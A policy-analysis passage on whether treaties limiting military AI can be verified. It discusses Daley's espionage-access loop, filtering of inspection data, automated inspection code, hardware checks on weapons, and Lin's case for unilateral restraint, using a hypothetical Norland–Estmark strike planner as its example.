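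Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with biological weapons for similar reasons. They attribute the lack of inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to the mix of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the civilian uses of most of the technology. They expect military AI to be even harder to inspect, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

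### Daley's loop

Daley's main argument is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. Restricted access leaves doubt about whether the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the state more afraid of spying.

The simplified example of Coe and Vaynman's theory shows how this could destroy a workable deal. The deal was worth 75 points to Estmark and held only if inspections caught cheating between 60 and 70 per cent of the time.

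Suppose the two sides settle on 65 per cent. Norland then worries about spying and withholds some records, which lowers the rate to 55 per cent, too low to deter cheating. Estmark's parliament then insists on 80 per cent. At that rate Estmark would learn enough to make an attack worth 80 points, more than the deal is worth, so Norland would be foolish to agree.

Better monitoring technology may make agreement harder, because AI that can find a forbidden training run in a mass of records can also find other secrets there.

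Daley's remedy is "filterability", separating the answer about compliance from everything else an inspector might learn. Assuming a particular kind of adversary, experts would state what each monitoring method could reveal beyond that answer. They would then try to extract secrets by repeating questions and combining the answers with other data. The treaty would also limit how long anyone could keep the records.

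In the example, an attack was worth 40 + 50p points to Estmark, where p is the chance of catching cheating. If filtering reduced this to 40 + 30p, an attack would be worth 64 points at a detection rate of 80 per cent, and only 70 even at 100 per cent. So the deal would survive the parliament's demand.

Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Verifying a whole treaty would involve far more, and no filter could control what a state's intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

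Daley would also test whether doubts about the checks are justified. Teams would disclose their funding and try to defeat the checks under conditions agreed in advance. Other researchers would repeat their work, and a panel that both sides trusted would handle the secret parts. Opponents would then find it harder to treat every imaginable trick as proof that a treaty was worthless. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It developed and tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions long before governments agreed on a full test ban. But its work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles.

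The loop is a plausible danger, but the nuclear record suggests that governments can escape it, since demands for access fell in three cases. The United States cut its request for test-ban inspections from 20 a year to seven as instruments improved, although the talks still failed to agree on inspections. It dropped its demand for "anywhere, anytime" inspections under the INF Treaty once the Soviet Union seemed likely to accept them. New START was less intrusive than START in most respects. Daley expects his measures to slow the loop rather than break it.

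### Code that can forget

Harack is more optimistic because a computer program could replace the human inspector. Inspectors remember what they see, and nobody can prove what they have forgotten. Programmers can write code that keeps and sends only what its task requires, and both governments can examine every byte of that code before it runs.

The strongest reason to think that AI could be easier to inspect than missiles is probably that a program could do the testing at a secure site. An American inspector at a Russian missile base could not avoid seeing the roads and the guards, but a testing program would have access only to the files it was given. This would also address part of Daley's worry, because the raw records would never reach an analyst in the other country.

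The result does reach the other country, though, and people there will remember it. The code also runs on hardware that a great power might be able to break into, as Harack accepts. And if a test gave an unclear result, officials would want experts to look at the underlying data, and those experts would remember what they saw.

Harack suggests some less sensitive uses, such as letting a state show that its civilian data centres were doing civilian work. Norland, for instance, could prove that its commercial computers were not running strike plans, while its military computers stayed closed to inspection. Estmark would learn nothing about the planner, but Norland would have fewer places to hide a second one.

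### Why weapons are harder than data centres

Harack and colleagues think that about five years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable, but rules for AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. These judgements are approximate and depend on governments deciding to make the effort.

Harack and colleagues are hopeful about data centres because the buildings stay in one place, where both sides can inspect the equipment and then watch it continuously. Engineers might also be able to design and install simple checking devices outside the AI chips within months, whereas new security features inside the chips would take years. In making this assessment, Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. But they conclude that methods available soon will suit civilian AI better than military AI.

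For weapons, they consider four ways to prove compliance and find a serious problem with each.

- The owner could show that the AI has no connection to the trigger. An inspector would have to study the weapon's design, and an enemy could use almost any detail of it to develop countermeasures.
- The owner could show that the onboard computer is too weak to run the weapon without human help. This exposes design details too.
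- The owner could show that the weapon carries an approved model. It could install different software as soon as the inspectors left, and nobody has yet built hardware that would reliably reveal the change.
- The owner could keep records of how it used the weapon and submit them later. The records would expose its operations, tactics and staff. Waiting several years would make them less sensitive but would also make the check less reassuring.

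A strike planner in a data centre avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't have to fit inside a weapon or work without a connection. But Norland could move it to a ship or command vehicle, and might want to anyway to protect it from attack. Estmark would then face many of the same difficulties as with a drone.

Four years before the Oxford assessment, Mittelsteadt's report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed making weapons easier to inspect by opening only the parts relevant to the treaty. On a drone, inspectors could examine the part that releases the bombs, while the operating system and other secret parts stayed closed. They would assume that AI might control any closed part, so the drone would fail unless orders to fire could come only from a part that they had examined and traced to a human operator.

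Mittelsteadt also suggested that inspectors look for AI chips instead of reading code. If the weapons-release system had no AI chip and no connection to one, AI probably did not control it. A brief hardware inspection would reveal fewer secrets than a software inspection. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly, and Mittelsteadt acknowledged that they might be enough for a small drone. He therefore saw the chip check as a first step before closer inspection. Existing weapons also rarely keep the release system this separate from other components, so armies would have to build the separation into new designs.

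This approach is better for checking who can fire weapons than for checking what a model recommends. Inspectors could perhaps confirm that Norland's strike planner had no direct connection to its missiles, but they would still not know whether the planner had advised an officer to attack Estmark's command.

### Restraint without verification

Lin, a Stanford security researcher, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellite images can show a state building submarines and silos, but not its software. Lin thinks inspections would add little, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without reading its code, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose.

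The second part of this argument is too strong if both sides accept intrusive equipment. Under Cankaya's design, the computers in the sealed room rerun a recorded request and compare the answers, so nobody has to read the code to work out its purpose. But the design covers only declared computers, and the equipment doesn't exist yet. Lin's conclusion therefore describes the present fairly well, and it may remain true of a small system that a state is determined to hide.

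Lin recommends that states limit their own use of AI without waiting for a treaty. An application is less risky if mistakes have small consequences, if people have time to review the output, and if they can compare it with a known right answer. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI, if companies already use something similar, and if there is a way to contain a failure.

By these criteria, Norland could reasonably use its planner to prepare options in peacetime, when officers have weeks to study them. Asking it for recommendations during a crisis would be much riskier, because time is short and there is no known right answer to check them against. Norland could immediately adopt a rule allowing only the peacetime use, without revealing anything. Estmark would have no proof that Norland was following the rule, and so little reason to relax its own forces, but the rule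 would still reduce the chance that bad advice from Norland's planner led to an attack.

States have a selfish reason for this kind of restraint. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which reported a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond the data to recognise the mistake. A rule requiring a person to make that check would have protected the United States whether or not Moscow could verify it.
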